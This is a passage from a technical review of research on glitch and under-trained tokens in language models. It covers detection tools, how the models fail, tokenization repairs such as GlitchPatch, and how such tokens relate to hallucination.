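Other researchers classify tokens by the model's answers, regardless of whether the tokens are under-trained. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length in characters. They called a token a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens in three vocabularies with a total of 182,517 entries.

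Testing a whole vocabulary this way took about six hours per model, so they built a faster tool, GlitchHunter. It uses their observation that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. The tool links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into tightly connected clusters. It tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster, discards clusters with too few failures, rebuilds the network from the remaining tokens, and repeats the process until there are no more clusters to discard. This took 73 minutes on average. In eight models, 99.4% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens by the three-task definition (its precision), and it found 63.2% of all glitch tokens (its recall).

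Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, compared the internal activations for tokens that Llama 2 could and could not repeat, and found that the two groups differed most in the later layers. Their tool prompts the model to repeat each token in a random 10% of the vocabulary and labels the token by whether the model succeeds. It also records the model's attention weights and other activations for those tokens, and compresses them to 75 numbers per token. A standard classifier trained on this data then labels the rest of the vocabulary. The tool retests every token the classifier flags and drops those that the model repeats correctly.

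That last step guarantees 100% precision, because the prompt that checks the answers also defines what a glitch token is. Recall is more informative, and averaged 64.5% over five models. The paper's abstract gives 0.86 for a score that combines precision and recall, but 100% precision and 64.5% recall give 0.78, which is the score in the paper's main comparison.

In the same comparison, GlitchHunter's recall was only 26.5%. Part of the reason is that the target had moved. Llama 2 7B shows how far the count depends on the test:

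| Test on Llama 2 7B | Flagged tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo: suspicious embedding, and under 1% probability on three repetition prompts | 20 | 0.06% |
| Li and colleagues: wrong answer on repetition, spelling or length, after three worked examples | about 2,300 | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues: wrong answer to one repetition request, without examples | 6,425 | 20% |

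The middle count follows from GlitchHunter's recall and the number of tokens it found. Land and Bartolo list the model only as Llama 2 7B, while the other two groups tested the chat version, which may account for some of the difference. But Zhang and colleagues used only one of the three tasks in Li and colleagues' definition and still flagged almost three times as many tokens in the same chat model. The wording of the request evidently has a large effect on the count. A chat model may add a comment, change the quotation marks or drop a space, none of which is related to how often the token appeared in training.

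Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, reduce this dependence on wording by requiring the model to fail with every one of several prompt templates. Their tool searches for tokens that make the model unsure what to write next. It measures this uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

If the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. If it spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the entropy is 4.6. The tool calculates how the entropy would change if the current token's embedding moved slightly, and uses this gradient to choose which nearby tokens to test next. An earlier version by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) reports that glitch tokens have higher entropy than normal ones. It scores detectors by the number of glitch tokens among the first 1,000 they select, and reports an average gain of over 10% over earlier methods. This kind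 of search can miss tokens that the model misreads with high confidence, because the entropy is then low.

### Why the newest counts are so much higher

The most recent large count uses GlitchQuiz, a test that Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, developed from the same three tasks. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, a preprint from October 2026, ran it on every vocabulary entry of ten models and labelled between 11.9% and 19.5% of the entries as glitch tokens. The preprint also gives the counts under narrower definitions, which convert to these shares of the vocabulary for half of the models:

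| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task | Share of glitch tokens that fail length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% | 18% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% | 29% |

Across all ten models, the models correctly repeated 45% of the glitch tokens. In each model, 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the length task, meaning the model could repeat and spell the token but miscounted its characters.

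Miscounting a token's letters is weak evidence that the token is under-trained. A model has to learn spelling indirectly, from the few places where text spells words out or discusses their letters, so it can use a common word correctly and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues reply that every model passes the length task on at least 80% of its vocabulary, so the failures are "largely token-specific" rather than a general inability to count. But token-specific failures need not come from under-training, since some well-known words are longer or harder to count than others.

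The two Llama 3.1 models help separate these explanations because they share a vocabulary and were trained on largely the same data, so a token that is rare for one is rare for the other. Yet length-only failures fall by 56%, from 5,447 in the 8B model to 2,390 in the 70B model, while repetition failures fall by only 14%. Most of the 8B model's length-only failures therefore reflect its limited ability rather than how rarely it saw the tokens.

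Li and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. The 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 also share a vocabulary and training data, but they have only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of about 34%. Rarity alone cannot explain why the two models fail on such different tokens. Glitch tokens made up between 2% and 3.4% of the text on average in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, so at least some of them must be common. GPT-3.5's list includes "hierarchy", and the list for Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama, includes "doesn", the first part of "doesn't".

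Without the spelling and length tasks, GlitchQuiz still flags between 6.8% and 9.6% of each vocabulary, about ten times the usual range in Land and Bartolo's study. Most of the difference must come from the tests. GlitchQuiz gives a bare instruction and requires the model's answer to match exactly, whereas Land and Bartolo show the pattern many times and accept any probability of 1% or more for the correct token. GlitchQuiz also includes the partial characters that they left out. Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, but this explains little of the difference. When they dropped that limit for OLMo, the total rose only from 175 to 191, or 0.4% of the tokens tested.

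Both counts are valid. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that their threshold leaves out tokens that can still cause trouble, and GlitchQuiz measures whether a model can handle a string correctly, which matters to users. But the two lists differ greatly in size, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

### What a sample of glitch tokens contains

Many experiments on false output and safety draw their tokens at random from a behavioural list. GlitchQuiz, for example, flags 22,026 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. If Llama 3.1 8B has a similar number and GlitchQuiz catches them all, they make up 2.5% of the list, or about 25 in a sample of 1,000. Even if the strict threshold behind the count of 556 missed four out of every five under-trained tokens, they would make up only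 about one in eight of the list. The average result for such a sample therefore mostly describes tokens that the model saw often enough but handles badly for some other reason.

Using only confirmed tokens avoids this problem, but Land and Bartolo confirm a token only if the model fails to repeat it. A later experiment therefore cannot use the same failure as evidence that under-trained tokens cause errors. For a fair test, researchers need to choose tokens by their embeddings or training-data frequency before looking at any output, as in the OLMo check, and compare them with common tokens of similar length and script.

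## Behavioural tests: do these tokens cause false output?

Under-trained tokens can make a model misreport its input. The clearest evidence is Land and Bartolo's check on OLMo, because they ranked tokens by their embeddings before looking at the model's output. OLMo failed to repeat 18% of the tokens with the most suspicious embeddings, compared with 0.03% of the rest.

Most other behavioural studies start from tokens on which a model has already failed. They show what the failures look like and whether they also occur in practical tasks, but they reveal less about the cause.

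### What models do with glitch tokens

Li and colleagues sorted the wrong answers that seven models gave to their 7,895 glitch tokens. Each prompt contained three solved examples, using "Hello", "215" and a run of punctuation, followed by the test token and the opening words of an answer, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string". The researchers set the temperature to zero and ran each experiment five times. Three of them classified the answers independently, then compared their categories and agreed on five.

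The averages below follow from their figures for six of the models, with the lowest and highest model in brackets:

| Class | Example | Share of repetition failures | Share of spelling failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | GPT-4 repeats "]!=" as "]=!=" | 53% (30–80%) | 28% (8–47%) |
| Question repetition | GPT-3.5-turbo answers "BundleOrNil" with "Of course! Here is the repeated string:" and nothing else | 24% (16–28%) | 24% (18–35%) |
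| Spelling mistake | Llama 2 13B repeats the German word "wurden" as "werden" | 13% (2–27%) | 37% (26–47%) |
| Hallucinatory completion | Llama 2 7B spells "atform" as "F-A-R-M-T-B" | 10% (1–16%) | 10% (3–18%) |
| Incapability | GPT-4 replies that the string is empty | 0.2% (0–1%) | 0.4% (0–3%) |

For the seventh model, text-davinci-003, the repetition shares for spelling mistakes, hallucinatory completions and question repetition all match the averages of the other six models to within 0.01 percentage points. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so these figures may not be a separate measurement.

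Few of these failures resemble the "SolidGoldMagikarp" case, in which a model replaced one word with an unrelated one. Only the hallucinatory completions do, and they make up less than 1% of repetition failures in GPT-4. The largest class, random characters, involves tokens made up entirely of symbols, which the models replace with other symbols. These tokens are especially common in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, where they make up 44% and 48% of all glitch tokens.

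Some wrong answers show that the model had learned what the token means. Vicuna repeated "Longrightarrow", a typesetting command for an implication arrow, as "consequently". Llama 2 13B spelled "marzo", the Italian and Spanish word for March, as "m-a-r-c-h-o". The embeddings of these tokens evidently hold useful information even though the models got the exact strings wrong, so such failures are poor evidence of under-training.

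The length task inflates the count of hallucinations because Li and colleagues class every wrong number as a hallucinatory completion. This includes errors that few people would call hallucinations, such as Llama 2 7B giving the length of "Bitmap" as 7 instead of 6.

One example in the incapability class is GPT-4 declining to repeat an offensive word, presumably because of safety training rather than trouble reading the token. The class may also miss cases, because the prompts had already begun the answer with "Of course!", which left the model little room to report a problem.

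GPT-4 sometimes responded as if an under-trained token were missing. When asked to spell "ContainerGap", it replied that the question contained no string and asked for one. A near-zero vector could cause this, because a Transformer treats a token with such a vector much like a blank. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's weights, so outsiders cannot check whether this token has one. This reply is less harmful than an invented word because the user can see that something went wrong.

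Without a limit on length, the models' answers to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens.

Larger models fail in similar ways. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, give examples from DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open model with 685 billion parameters:

| Task | String | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Azalera | saysay |
| Repeat | ennettuna | abcabcabcabc |
| Spell | ispiele | e-x-i-m-p-l-e |
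| Spell | usztus | k-u-t-s-z-t-u-s |
| Count characters | Kapunoang (9) | 3 |
| Count characters | ennettuna (9) | 2 |

Fan and colleagues call these answers hallucinations. At least one is not arbitrary, because "ispiele" is the end of "Beispiele", the German word for "examples", and the model spelled something close to "example". As with "marzo", it seems to have retained the meaning but not the spelling. These few selected cases show that model size alone does not prevent such errors, but they cannot show how common the errors are.

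### How often the tokens appear in real text

A model's inability to repeat a token matters little unless people type that token. In the instructions and chatbot conversations that Li and colleagues searched, the share of glitch tokens ranged from 0.9% to 6.7%, depending on the model and the collection.

The listed tokens that account for most of these counts must be harmless in ordinary sentences. In the largest collection, 10.9 million of 415 million tokens were on GPT-4's list, or about one in 38. If each of them caused a visible error, GPT-4 would have made about ten visible errors on a page of 400 tokens, and users would have noticed.

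The comparison with GPT-3.5-turbo also suggests that a few common tokens account for most of the total. The two models share a tokenizer, but GPT-3.5-turbo's glitch tokens made up 1.2% of the same conversations, compared with 2.6% for GPT-4's. GPT-4 is the stronger model, so it would be odd if it mishandled twice as much everyday text.

Tang and colleagues found far fewer glitch tokens in benchmark questions than there were in the chatbot conversations, although their lists cover a larger part of each vocabulary. They checked 3,164 exam questions, science questions, school maths problems and programming tasks for each of ten models. On average, 1.9% of the items contained a glitch token, ranging from 0.6% for school maths to 7.6% for programming tasks. If one token in 50 were a glitch token, as in the chatbot conversations, most of the longer questions would contain at least one.

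### Tests on useful tasks

Repeating a string on request is an artificial task. To see whether failures extend to practical ones, Tang and colleagues drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random for each of five models and put them into three kinds of prompt:

- In the entity questions, the model had to answer a question about something whose name contained the token. GPT-5.6-Terra, another language model, judged whether the answer was relevant to the named entity.
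- In verbatim copying, the model had to repeat a whole sentence of 15 to 25 tokens. Apart from spacing, every character had to match.
- In code completion, the token served as the name of a variable or function. The model had to finish the function and use the name correctly.

| Model | Entity questions | Verbatim copying | Code identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 45.2% | 56.3% |
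| Qwen3.8 27B | 45.8% | 39.5% | 54.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 45.8% | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 43.9% | 36.7% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 36.4% | 33.3% | 45.6% |
| Mean | 43.7% | 39.5% | 52.6% |

Mean accuracy over all three tasks was 45.2%, and 70.7% of the sampled tokens caused at least one failure. Detected glitch tokens therefore often cause failures in normal sentences and programs as well as in the detection test.

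The failures are concentrated in some of the tokens. If failures on the three tasks were independent, about 91% of the tokens would have caused at least one. The actual figure was 70.7%, and those tokens caused failures on an average of 2.3 of the three tasks. The other 29% caused none. The detection test therefore seems to flag both tokens that the models handle badly almost everywhere and tokens that they handle well in practice.

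Tang and colleagues report no accuracy for ordinary tokens on these three tasks, so it is harder to tell how much of the failure rate comes from the tokens. Without that baseline, 45.2% could be a large drop or a moderate one. A small model may make mistakes when copying any long sentence, and one wrong word elsewhere in the sentence counts as a failure.

The baseline appears to be well below 100%. In the table, accuracy on entity questions and code identifiers follows the models' general ability, measured by their average score on four standard benchmarks. Mistral and Gemma 4 E4B, the weakest of the five on those benchmarks, repeated about 51% of their glitch tokens correctly in the bare repetition test but copied only 37% and 33% of the sentences. The additional failures may be ordinary copying errors. Even after Tang and colleagues replaced the tokens with better-learned ones, mean accuracy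 was only 67.8%.

Obscurity also confounds the entity questions. An organisation or product with an unusual name is often obscure, so a model may have learned little about it even if it processes the name correctly. A fair comparison would use equally obscure entities whose names consist of ordinary tokens, or the same names split into different tokens.

The results also do not isolate under-trained tokens, which are probably a small minority of the sample. Their failure rate could be much higher than the sample averages.

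### One space in "fortawesome"

Tang and colleagues show how a misread token can lead to a false statement. When they asked a model about "fort awesome", with a space, it described a library of icons for websites. When they removed the space, it described a game about building forts.

The version with a space consists of ordinary tokens, while "fortawesome" is a single vocabulary entry. The model can connect that entry with "fort" and "awesome" only if it learned to during training.

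The answer about forts suggests that training had taught the model part of the connection, since an embedding with no information would not point to forts. Programmers often write "fortawesome" because it begins the names of the icon library's software packages, so the token may have appeared many times in code but seldom in prose that explains what it refers to. In that case, the problem would be a lack of varied contexts rather than a lack of examples.

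Li and colleagues describe a similar case with a token that does seem to be under-trained. When they asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome, the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model gave a suitable answer. After they deleted a space, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes.

In both cases, removing a space changed the text as well as the tokens. A person would barely notice the difference, but the models' answers changed completely.

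### Misreading the input and inventing facts

In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) use "faithfulness hallucination" for input-conflicting output and "factuality hallucination" for factual hallucination. They count self-contradiction as a failure of faithfulness.

Nearly all the results for glitch tokens are about faithfulness. Tests of repetition, spelling, length, verbatim copying and code identifiers all check whether the model handled a string in the prompt correctly, not whether its claims about the world outside the prompt are true.

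The entity questions come closest to testing for factual hallucination, but the judge scored answers for relevance to the named entity, not for truth. An answer that described the right company but gave a false founding date could pass, and one admitting that the model did not recognise the name might fail. The failure rate of 56.3% could therefore be higher or lower than the rate of invented facts.

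The entity questions do support the indirect route, in which the model makes a factual error because it misreads a name, as with the game about forts. The result looks like any other factual hallucination to a user who doesn't know the right answer. A developer would need a different remedy, however, because teaching the model more facts about the icon library would not help if the model failed to recognise the library's name.

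The error also tends to stay close to the token. Tang and colleagues took 500 glitch tokens for each of three models, put them in sentences of 40 to 60 tokens, and asked questions that depended only on the other words. The models answered 87% to 92% of the questions correctly. The test again had no baseline without glitch tokens, and it used only tokens that at least one repair method could fix. Even so, these models clearly understood most of the sentence.

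### Why models invent facts without such tokens

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes factual hallucination to the statistics of training and to the way developers grade models. This is the leading general explanation, and it does not involve damaged embeddings.

Their statistical argument compares writing a true statement with recognising one. A language model can classify a mixture of half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. If it accepts 20% of the false statements, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have more than 20% of the model's total probability. The model will therefore write a false statement more than 20% of the time. The same mistakes give the classifier an error rate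 of only 10%, because false statements are half of the mixture.

This is the source of the factor of 2 in the result that Kalai and colleagues prove:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability of writing a false statement, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate, |V| and |E| are the numbers of true and false statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. The last two terms account for true statements that the model rejects, and both are usually small. For birthdays, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the classifier's error rate is 10% and δ is 0.02, the model writes false statements at least 17.7% of the time.

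Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can recognise a true one only if it has seen it before. Kalai and colleagues estimate from this that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its main training. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

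This account concerns rare facts rather than rare tokens. Every token in "Her birthday is 7 March" is common, and the model may have an excellent embedding for each, yet the fact may appear only once in its training data or not at all. Better embeddings would not supply the missing date. The proof also makes no assumption about Transformers or next-word prediction, so it applies even to a model with no under-trained tokens.

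The second part of the explanation is that, after the main training, developers who select and tune models for high benchmark scores end up favouring models that guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting doubt earns none.

Training that rewards guessing could also help explain how models respond to glitch tokens. A model that cannot identify "fortawesome" could ask what it means, but after such training it is more likely to pick something plausible and describe it with confidence. The token would cause the misreading, and guessing would turn it into a false statement. None of these studies tested this combination, but Kalai and colleagues allow for it in general terms when they note that a particular architecture can add errors.

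They also give an example that weakens some of the evidence from spelling and length tests. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-V3 presumably saw its own name often in training, so rarity probably didn't cause the mistake.

### Do surveys of hallucination mention these tokens?

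Two recent surveys list the causes of hallucination in detail, and neither includes tokenization or under-trained tokens. Alansari and Luqman cover six stages of a model's development, from data collection to everyday use. The causes they list include false and outdated training data, attention spread too thinly over long texts, fine-tuning that encourages confident answers, and randomness in choosing the next word. The entry closest to under-trained tokens is "long-tail knowledge", meaning facts about obscure subjects that seldom appear in the training data. As with birthdays, the fact is rare rather than the token.

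*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists ten causes of hallucination: three in the data, three in training and four in use. The closest to under-trained tokens is extrapolation beyond the training data. In the paper's example, a model asked for the population of Atlantis may answer with a specific number although the city does not exist. An under-trained token is also unlike anything in the training data, but the question about Atlantis contains no such token.

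The omission is only weak evidence that the tokens play no part. Lamba and colleagues searched for phrases such as "LLM hallucination" and based their analysis on 30 studies, so they could easily have missed work on glitch tokens. But the omission does show that these accounts explain hallucination without referring to under-trained tokens, whereas papers on glitch tokens often present hallucination as one of the tokens' main effects.

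### How many errors could they explain?

None of these works estimates what share of everyday hallucinations under-trained tokens cause, but the benchmark results from Tang and colleagues allow a rough upper limit on their share of wrong answers in one setting.

Across the four benchmarks, the ten models gave 31,640 answers, of which 8,337 were wrong. A glitch token occurred in 595 of the questions. Accuracy figures exist for 489 of these, and the models got 166 wrong. Even if they also got the other 106 wrong, questions with a glitch token would account for only 272 of the 8,337 errors, or 3.3%.

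Most of those errors probably had other causes, since the models did about as well on questions with a glitch token as on the rest:

| Benchmark | Questions with a glitch token | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 221 | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 118 | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 49 | 73.5% | 84.7% |
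| HumanEval (programming) | 101 | 69.3% | 60.1% |

The models answered 323 of the 489 questions correctly, close to the 325 expected from the overall accuracy for each benchmark if glitch tokens made no difference. The small samples could hide a modest effect, and the comparison does not adjust for which models had the most glitch tokens in their questions. But when Tang and colleagues swapped the tokens, the outcome changed for only 7 questions.

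The entity questions differ from the maths problems because their answers depend on the token. If the model misreads a person's unusual name in a maths problem, the solution stays the same, but misreading it in a question about that person changes the answer.

The upper limit applies to carefully edited questions, mostly in English, and covers all wrong answers, including mistakes in reasoning. Support logs full of usernames, product codes and software package names could contain many more tokens that matter to the answer. No one knows how many glitch tokens such text contains or how many errors they cause.

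## Interventions: the same text with different tokens

Rare names usually belong to obscure subjects, so comparing rare tokens with common ones can't show whether a model's mistake comes from the token or from a lack of training data about the subject. Changing the tokens while keeping the text the same can separate the two explanations. The toy tokenizer described earlier turns "xqz" into a single token, its canonical tokenization. A researcher can bypass the tokenizer and give the model the tokens "x", "q" and "z" instead, which is a retokenization. The subject is just as obscure as before, so if the model now answers correctly, obscurity alone did not cause the earlier mistake.

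It is harder to show that under-training caused the failure, because splitting the text into different tokens changes several things at once. The model receives different embeddings, but it also receives more tokens, and short tokens carry clearer information about spelling.

### Can models read an unusual split?

Retokenization is only useful if models can read splits that their tokenizers never produce. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this with three chat models and 20 benchmarks. They split the text of each question either at random into smaller tokens or into single characters. The table shows how much of its usual score each model kept on average:

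| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages overstate the weaker results, because a model can still score points on multiple-choice questions by guessing. With single-character tokens, OLMo 2's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test with four options per question, fell from 68.0% to 28.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5's fell only from 79.6% to 72.2%.

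Scores generally dropped further as the pieces got smaller. Repairing a glitch token means re-splitting only one word in an otherwise normal prompt, so it should lower scores much less than these tests did. But an unusual split normally hurts performance, so if a model handles a string better after it is re-split, there was probably something wrong with the original token.

Tasks about letters and digits are an exception. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to count a letter in vocabulary entries of five to ten characters, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% with single-character tokens. On sums with ten-digit numbers, it rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when they grouped the digits in threes from the right, as in 1,234,567,890, instead of from the left. There is no reason to think most of the original tokens were under-trained. A new split can therefore fix a spelling or counting error even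 if the original embedding is good.

Models seem to learn to cope with unusual token splits during instruction tuning. When a prompt was split into single characters, models without this training wrote things like "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model understand the text but treat it as misspelled. A base model continues in the same style, while a chat model has learned that its answer need not resemble the question. Retokenization is therefore a cleaner test for chat models than for GPT-2 or GPT-J, which might fail to copy a string because the split is unfamiliar.

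### Improbable bigrams

The clearest experiment with a fixed text uses tokens that begin or end partway through a character. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, built phrases from pairs of such tokens. For example, one token contains "サー" and the first two of the three bytes in the Japanese character "ミ", and another contains the third byte and "能". Together they spell "サーミ能".

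To find such pairs, Jang and colleagues sorted the incomplete tokens into those that end partway through a character and those that begin partway through one, then paired tokens whose leftover bytes form a complete character. They converted each pair to text, retokenized it and kept the pair only if the same two tokens came back, so that an ordinary user could trigger it. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 incomplete tokens and about 71,000 possible pairs.

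They finally selected phrases that mix writing systems, assuming the model had probably never seen them. This criterion is rough, since ordinary Japanese routinely mixes katakana and Chinese characters.

To exclude under-trained tokens, Jang and colleagues ranked each vocabulary by Land and Bartolo's embedding scores and discarded the less-trained half. For each bigram, they built a control phrase from two complete tokens with almost the same ranks as the bigram's tokens. They gave each model every phrase in four prompts, such as a request to repeat it and a question about its meaning. They counted a failure only if none of the four responses reproduced the phrase correctly.

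They then repeated the test with the same phrases split at character boundaries, so that "サーミ能" became "サー", "ミ" and "能":

| Model | Control phrases | Improbable bigrams, normal split | Same bigrams, new split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 20% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 73% | 1% |
| Command-R | 8% | 49% | 55% |

In Llama 3.1, the new split removed about 90% of the failures. It should have made the task harder, because the tokenizer never produces this split and the model has to reproduce more tokens. The original tokens must therefore have caused most of the failures. These tokens came from the better-trained half of the vocabulary, so an unfamiliar combination of trained tokens is enough to cause output that conflicts with the input.

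An odd combination alone does not seem to be enough, however, since most models repeated nearly all of the control phrases, which also joined two more or less arbitrary tokens. Jang and colleagues suggest that incomplete tokens depend unusually heavily on their neighbours. Such a token can appear only next to others that complete its character, and its leftover bytes may belong to many unrelated characters. The model has to use the neighbouring token to identify the right one, which is difficult when that neighbour is unfamiliar.

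Command-R is an exception. All 100 of its phrases contained Hebrew, and the 81 that combined Hebrew with Korean did worse with the new split. But when Jang and colleagues tried 38 Hebrew–Korean phrases on Llama 3.1, the new split reduced failures from 32 to 20, so the languages alone don't explain the result. They wonder whether Command-R's very large vocabulary affected how well it learned its tokens, but did not test this.

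The experiment measured repetition, not factual hallucination. Jang and colleagues sometimes saw models confidently explain terms that probably don't exist. They could not score these explanations, partly because the phrases were in many languages they don't read and partly because the models also made many mistakes about ordinary terms in less common languages.

### Deleting merge rules

The most obvious way to remove a glitch token is to delete the merge rule that creates it, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this on two models before they developed GlitchPatch, a repair tool that changes only the tokens in the input. They again counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters.

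| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.8% | 40.7% |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Glitch tokens in vocabulary, before | 17.2% | 11.9% |
| Glitch tokens in vocabulary, after | 18.9% | 12.7% |

Deleting the merge rules did more harm than good. In Llama, it fixed about 8,100 tokens but broke about 10,300, because BPE builds long tokens from shorter ones. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule, "Infrastructure" is split into three tokens, and the model fails at least one of the tests on a word it had handled correctly.

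"Infrastructure" is not a rare word, so this failure must come from the new split. The tests are evidently sensitive to how a string is split, whether or not training neglected the original token. Deleting more rules to get smaller pieces did not consistently help. Llama's fix rate went from 36.8% to 33.1% and then 37.8%, while Qwen's peaked at 44.2% after the second round.

Tang and colleagues also tested a method that avoids the damage to normal words. They left the merge rules alone and replaced glitch tokens only where they appeared in the input. In three models, splitting each glitch token into the two parts joined by its last merge fixed 38% to 44% of them, and splitting each into single characters or bytes fixed 48% to 54%.

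### Choosing a split for each token

GlitchPatch searches for a separate replacement for each glitch token. It considers every way to build the same string from tokens that passed all three tests, including combinations that BPE would never produce. It then narrows these to eight candidates using a quick estimate based on how often the model fails on each piece and each neighbouring pair.

The model then has to repeat the string, spell it and count its characters with each candidate. Candidates that pass all three checks go on to 12 more prompts, and the tool gives them a score:

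score = fixed/12 − 2 × broken/passed before − 0.02 × added tokens/8

Suppose a model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token. If a replacement adds two tokens, fixes 7 of the 8 failures and breaks nothing, it scores 0.583 − 0.005, or about 0.58. If it fixes the same 7 but breaks one of the four prompts that passed before, it loses another 0.5 and scores about 0.08. The tool accepts the best candidate if it scores above 0.05 and passes four further prompts, and otherwise keeps the original token.

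Across ten models, this fixed an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5% in Gemma 4 E4B to 91.0% in Llama 3.1 70B. It broke no normal tokens, because it never replaces them.

The search accounts for much of this success. In Qwen3.8, testing only the top candidate fixed 71.8% of glitch tokens, compared with 87.5% for eight candidates and 87.9% for sixteen. The replacements also work with prompts other than those used to find them. The final test used different wording, and only 1.7% of Qwen's glitch tokens received a replacement that then failed it. But the 85.1% figure describes the best split found for each token, so the 38% to 54% from the fixed rules is a better guide to the effect of splitting itself.

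### Reading the token without having to write it

Repetition is an imperfect test of a repair. Training lowers the output scores of rare tokens, so splitting one into common pieces might help the model write the string even if it could already read the original token.

Questions about a named entity avoid most of this problem, since a good answer need not contain the name. In their tests with 2,000 glitch tokens per model, Tang and colleagues asked the same questions before and after the repair:

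| Task | Original tokens | After GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Entity questions | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Verbatim copying | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Code identifiers | 52.6% | 68.3% |

The 25.6-point gain on entity questions is the best evidence so far that tokenization causes misreadings in realistic prompts. The entities were equally obscure in both conditions, so that cannot explain the gain, and the tool did not use questions of this kind to select its replacements. The repair also made the model describe "fortawesome" as an icon library, with no need to add a space.

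These questions still lack a control in which ordinary names are split differently. Zheng and colleagues found that all three of their models did worse on WikidataQA, a set of short factual questions, when the text was split at random, so it is unlikely that just any new split would have helped. But they re-split the whole question rather than one name, so the comparison is rough.

Tang and colleagues also tested how well the models could predict the text after a glitch token. For each of the ten models, they put 1,000 glitch tokens into passages of about 200 tokens and calculated the loss on the next 32 tokens, which were identical before and after the repair. The repair lowered the loss by 3.8% on average, so the models predicted the following text slightly better from the pieces than from the original token. This result is easier to interpret than most because predicting the next words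 involves no spelling or counting. The effect may be small because the rest of the passage already provides most of the information needed for the prediction.

### What happens inside the model

Other researchers have looked for the fault in the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt. Besides attention, each layer of a Transformer has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. In the models discussed here, the MLP computes two sets of values and multiplies them, so one set gates the other.

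Zhang and colleagues found that MLP values for normal tokens formed a compact cluster in Llama 2, while those for glitch tokens were scattered. In Qwen 7B, the attention weights they examined mostly lay between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. Fan and colleagues compared the parts of each layer in Mistral 7B and found that normal and glitch tokens differed much more in the two sets of MLP values than in the attention outputs. In both studies, the differences grew towards the later layers.

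Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies a small early disturbance until it affects the output. They may be right, but the results also have a simpler explanation. Both research groups sorted tokens by whether the model repeated them correctly. Because the later layers prepare the model's answer, prompts that lead to wrong answers would differ from the others in those layers whatever the cause. To show that the abnormal values affect the output, researchers have to change them.

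### Repairs inside the model

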